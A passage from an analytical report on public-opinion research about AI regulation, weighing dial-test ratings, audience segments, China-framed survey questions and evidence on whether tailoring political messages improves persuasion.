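| Everyone | 100% | 75.4 | 72.7 | 72.2 | 70.4 | 67.1 |

The live ratings show which passages people liked. The copyright message gained 11.6 points in eight seconds when the speaker called the companies' behaviour "robbery". The regulator message rose by 11 to 18 points in every segment as the speaker described the regulator's powers. People liked the patriotic opening of the workers message, but its rating fell below 50 among the Disengaged Traditionalists and the Uncertain Middle when the speaker said that global corporations wanted to replace British workers.

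The long-term risk message had the weakest live response. After ten seconds it scored 53.9, while the other four scored between 61 and 63, and it finished at 66.1. In the focus groups, one participant called the idea of losing control of AI "scaremongering" and another said people could just pull the plug. The growth message had the best start, and by the end its scores in the six segments were within about two points. In the second rating they were up to 16 points apart, with Market Optimists at 75 and the Uncertain Middle at 60.

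Stone also reports large rises between the live score and the second rating, for example from 61 to 84 for copyright among Alarmed Populists. Much of this comes from averaging the live score over the whole recording, including the first seconds, when every slider had just left 50. For the public as a whole, the slider position at the end of the regulator message was 72.2, almost the same as the second rating of 72.7. The score for the long-term message did rise, from 66.1 to 70.4.

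The differences between segments changed more. At the end of every message, all six segments were within five points of each other on the slider. In the second ratings, the highest and lowest segments were 14 to 19 points apart. The case for tailoring therefore depends on which of the two ratings better reflects how persuasive a message is.

Another problem with the slider is that a low score can mean different things. When scores dropped during the workers message, Stone concluded that people disliked the prospect of losing jobs, not the message, and that the passage was "working as intended". He took low scores for the long-term message as a sign that people weren't engaged. Either reading may be right, but the scores alone don't show which one applies.

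Stone's main advice is to name who is responsible, describe a concrete harm and offer a clear remedy, which he calls the "single strongest predictor" of a message's success. Five messages are too few to show that, since they also differed in subject and wording. The copyright message may have won because people sympathise with artists, or because "robbery" is a strong word. The weak live response to long-term risk is consistent with Seismic's American MaxDiff test, in which existential risk had the lowest average score.

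### What tailoring would gain

The second ratings give a rough estimate of how much tailoring could add. Suppose a campaign could identify everyone's segment and send each person the message that their segment rated highest. Alarmed Populists, Pragmatic Sceptics and the Uncertain Middle would get copyright, Disengaged Traditionalists would get workers, Hopeful Regulators would get the regulator, and Market Optimists would get growth. The gain over sending copyright to everyone is

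$$G=\sum_k w_k\left(\max_m s_{km}-s_{k,\text{copyright}}\right)$$

where w_k is the size of segment k and s_km is its rating of message m. With the unrounded scores, the average rises from 75.4 to 76.4, so perfect tailoring would gain one point out of 100.

Market Optimists account for about 0.85 points of that gain, because they rated the growth message 5.2 points above the copyright one. But a campaign for strong regulation would have little reason to send the growth message, which is the closest to what the industry would say. Without it, Market Optimists would get the copyright message too, and the gain from tailoring would fall to about 0.2 points. Even that is probably too high, because the highest of several scores is likely to be high partly by chance. The Hopeful Regulators' preference for the regulator message over the copyright one, for instance, is at most half a point.

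Choosing one good message for everyone matters more than matching messages to segments. The four messages other than growth have an average rating of 72.7, so a campaign that tested them and sent everyone the copyright message would gain 2.7 points over one that picked among the four at random. Tailoring the messages to segments after that would add less than a tenth as much.

A real campaign would also send some people the wrong message. A Market Optimist who hears the growth message instead of the copyright one gives a rating 5.2 points higher, but an Alarmed Populist gives one 22.9 points lower. If a fifth of the people who received the growth message were Alarmed Populists, the campaign would lose more than it gained. If the mistaken recipients were instead typical of everyone who isn't a Market Optimist, the campaign would lose more than it gained once they made up about a third of the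 audience.

The Californian dial test had a similar result. Respondents also rated five messages, and Diffusion reports that "Fair Costs, Shared Gains" came first in every segment except the Market Optimists, both live and afterwards. This message blamed corporations for using AI and personal data to raise prices, and called for a legal guarantee of fair pricing. Market Optimists preferred the industry's message, "Trust Innovators". A campaign for regulation could therefore have used the same message for at least 86% of Californians, since none of the other four rated higher in their segments.

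Segments may be more useful for finding out which messages to avoid. The British survey asked people to choose between reining in billionaires who use AI to expand their fortunes and supporting the businesses and scientists who drive innovation. Among Alarmed Populists, 91% chose reining in billionaires, compared with 44% of Hopeful Regulators and 31% of Market Optimists. When the question instead described billionaires using AI to take over people's lives and the country, the shares were 85%, 41% and 42%. Diffusion recommends casting American technology billionaires as the villain. That would suit an appeal to the Populists but might put off the Hopeful Regulators, whose support Diffusion also wants to keep.

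A campaign can deal with such differences by rewriting one message instead of writing several. Focus groups with professional participants disliked the patriotic opening of the workers message, and one employment lawyer suggested keeping the substance but replacing the opening with examples from call centres, hospitals, warehouses and classrooms. Stone agrees. Engagious similarly replaced the warnings from the heads of AI companies in its American dial tests.

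### What happened when the question mentioned China

The strongest evidence that segments respond differently comes from a question about China. Diffusion asked Californians how important it was for America to advance AI, and another version of the question added "before China does". Mentioning China lowered net importance (the share who thought advancing AI was important minus the share who didn't) from +77 to +44 among Market Optimists and raised it from −39 to +2 among Alarmed Populists.

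It is unclear whether the same people answered both versions. Diffusion refers to "split testing", which normally means that each person sees only one version, chosen at random. But it also says each test gave respondents two ways of framing an issue, and it gives no group sizes. The label "A/B testing" doesn't make this clear either, because the British report uses it both for questions that different people answered and for questions that everyone answered twice.

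If everyone answered both versions, the second answer may partly be a reaction to the first. A Market Optimist who had just called AI important might have taken the second question to be about rivalry with China, and objected to that. If each person saw one version, about 98 of the 196 or so Market Optimists answered each, and the margin of error on the change was roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-0.77^2}{98}+\frac{1-0.44^2}{98}}\approx 0.22$$

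or 22 points, and somewhat more after weighting. For the Alarmed Populists it was about 23 points. Both changes are larger than this, so they are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Even so, most Californians moved in the same direction. Net importance rose by 15 points in the whole sample and by eight among the Pragmatic Skeptics, so it must have risen by an average of about 20 points among the Hopeful Regulators and the Cautiously Disengaged. Market Optimists, 14% of the state, were probably the only large exception.

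Stone concludes that talk of China "diminished" the Market Optimists' enthusiasm. Another explanation is that the two versions measured different things. Diffusion built the segments largely from attitudes to AI, so their answers to a question only about AI should differ widely. Answers to a question that also involves competition with China depend partly on views of China, and the segments may differ less on those. The two extremes would then give closer answers, as they did here, even if nobody's view of AI had changed.

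The British survey repeated the test with a clearer design. It randomly split respondents into three groups and asked how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI capabilities. The first group got the plain question. The second group's version ended with "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and the third's with "before China does". The table shows net importance.

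| Segment | Plain question | Mentions the United States | Mentions China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Market Optimists | +80 | +73 | +62 |
| Hopeful Regulators | +74 | +79 | +77 |
| Pragmatic Sceptics | +34 | +53 | +34 |
| Uncertain Middle | +37 | +52 | +21 |
| Disengaged Traditionalists | +66 | +74 | +67 |
| Alarmed Populists | +41 | +74 | +51 |

(One version of the British report captions these figures as answers about laws to regulate AI, but the underlying percentages match those for the question on AI capabilities.)

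Again, mentioning China lowered the figure among Market Optimists, but by only 18 points, and raised it among Alarmed Populists by only 10. About 150 Market Optimists answered each version, which gives a margin of error of roughly 15 points, or more than 20 after weighting, so their fall may be due to chance. The only change in the table clearly larger than its margin of error is the 33-point rise among Alarmed Populists when the question mentioned the United States.

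As in the Californian dial test, one version, which mentioned dependence on the United States, did best in every segment except the Market Optimists. A campaign for British AI could use that message for everyone and lose little. But if the aim is to increase the share who say "extremely important", mentioning China worked better among Hopeful Regulators (49%, against 37% for the United States).

Diffusion also compares the effects by party, and warns that mentioning the wrong country to the wrong voters "backfires". Its main example is people who voted Green in 2024. The share of them who thought British AI very or extremely important fell from 39% to 31% when the question mentioned China. But only about 6% of the sample said they had voted Green, or around 55 people per version of the question, so an eight-point fall could easily be chance.

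None of these questions was about regulation. A campaign for stricter rules may not want people to think that advancing AI is important, and Diffusion warns that opponents could cite competition with China to argue against regulation. The Californian result therefore helps the campaign mainly by showing which audience its opponents might win over.

### Ratings of persuasiveness and changes of opinion

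A dial test measures how persuasive people think a message is, which can differ from how much it persuades them. People tend to give high ratings to arguments they already agree with. Alarmed Populists rated the regulator message 79, but 96% of them already wanted stronger laws, so it could hardly have increased that support. Someone in the Uncertain Middle might rate the same message as mediocre and still become slightly more in favour of a regulator.

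The British survey offers some evidence that the segment that rates messages lowest is not necessarily the hardest to persuade. It asked how important human oversight of decisions was, gave people information about the favourability of AI companies, and asked again. Net importance rose in all six segments. The Uncertain Middle had rated every message in the dial test lower than any other segment did, but had the largest rise on this question, from +55 to +71. Alarmed Populists rose only from +85 to +91, partly because their score was already high. There was no control group, so the information may not have caused these changes.

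Research on other subjects also suggests that ratings are a poor guide to persuasion. O'Keefe (2018), in *Message pretesting using assessments of expected or perceived persuasiveness*, reviewed studies that compared pairs of messages on both ratings and actual persuasion. The higher-rated message was more persuasive only a little more than half the time. The copyright message's lead in the dial test is therefore weak evidence that it would change the most minds, and the same caution applies to the tailoring calculation.

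Experiments that measure opinions find that different groups often respond to the same message in much the same way. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Alexander Coppock analysed a series of survey experiments and found that persuasive information generally moves people on opposite sides of an issue towards the message by similar amounts, though they still disagree afterwards. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (2020), Coppock, Hill and Vavreck tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The average effect was small, and it was similar for Democrats, Republicans and independents.

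The effect of message m on segment k can be written as

$$e_{km}=a_m+b_k+c_{km}$$

where a_m is how well the message works in general, b_k is how easily the segment is persuaded in general, and c_km is how much better or worse this message works on this segment than those two would predict. Tailoring can gain something only from the last term. If segments move in parallel, it is close to zero, and the best message for one segment is the best for all of them. A segment can differ widely from the others in its opinions, or in how easily it changes them, and still not need its own message.

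Tailoring worked in one experiment on political messages. In *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) measured how much different advertisements changed people's views on a policy. They used machine learning to predict which would work best on whom, then tested those choices on new people. When all the advertisements were about the same policy, tailoring was at least 70% more persuasive on average than the alternatives, which included sending everyone the single best advertisement.

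That advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies Tappin and colleagues studied, and it was smaller when they used tailoring to choose which policy to talk about. Using more than one personal trait to choose the advertisement added no detectable benefit, so a campaign may not need a detailed segmentation to tailor well. They also chose advertisements by their measured effects on opinion, whereas Diffusion's advice relies mostly on ratings and descriptions of each segment.

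The climate experiments also gave little reason to write a separate message for every segment, though they suggested that a badly matched message could do harm. A direct test for AI would randomly give some people the message recommended for their segment, others the best single message and a control group nothing, then compare their opinions. The study would have to be large. Battiston and colleagues' pessimistic statement raised support for political intervention by 6.7 points, from 64%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of tailoring such a message, researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group if tailoring made it 70% more effective, and about 70,000 if tailoring made it 10% more effective.
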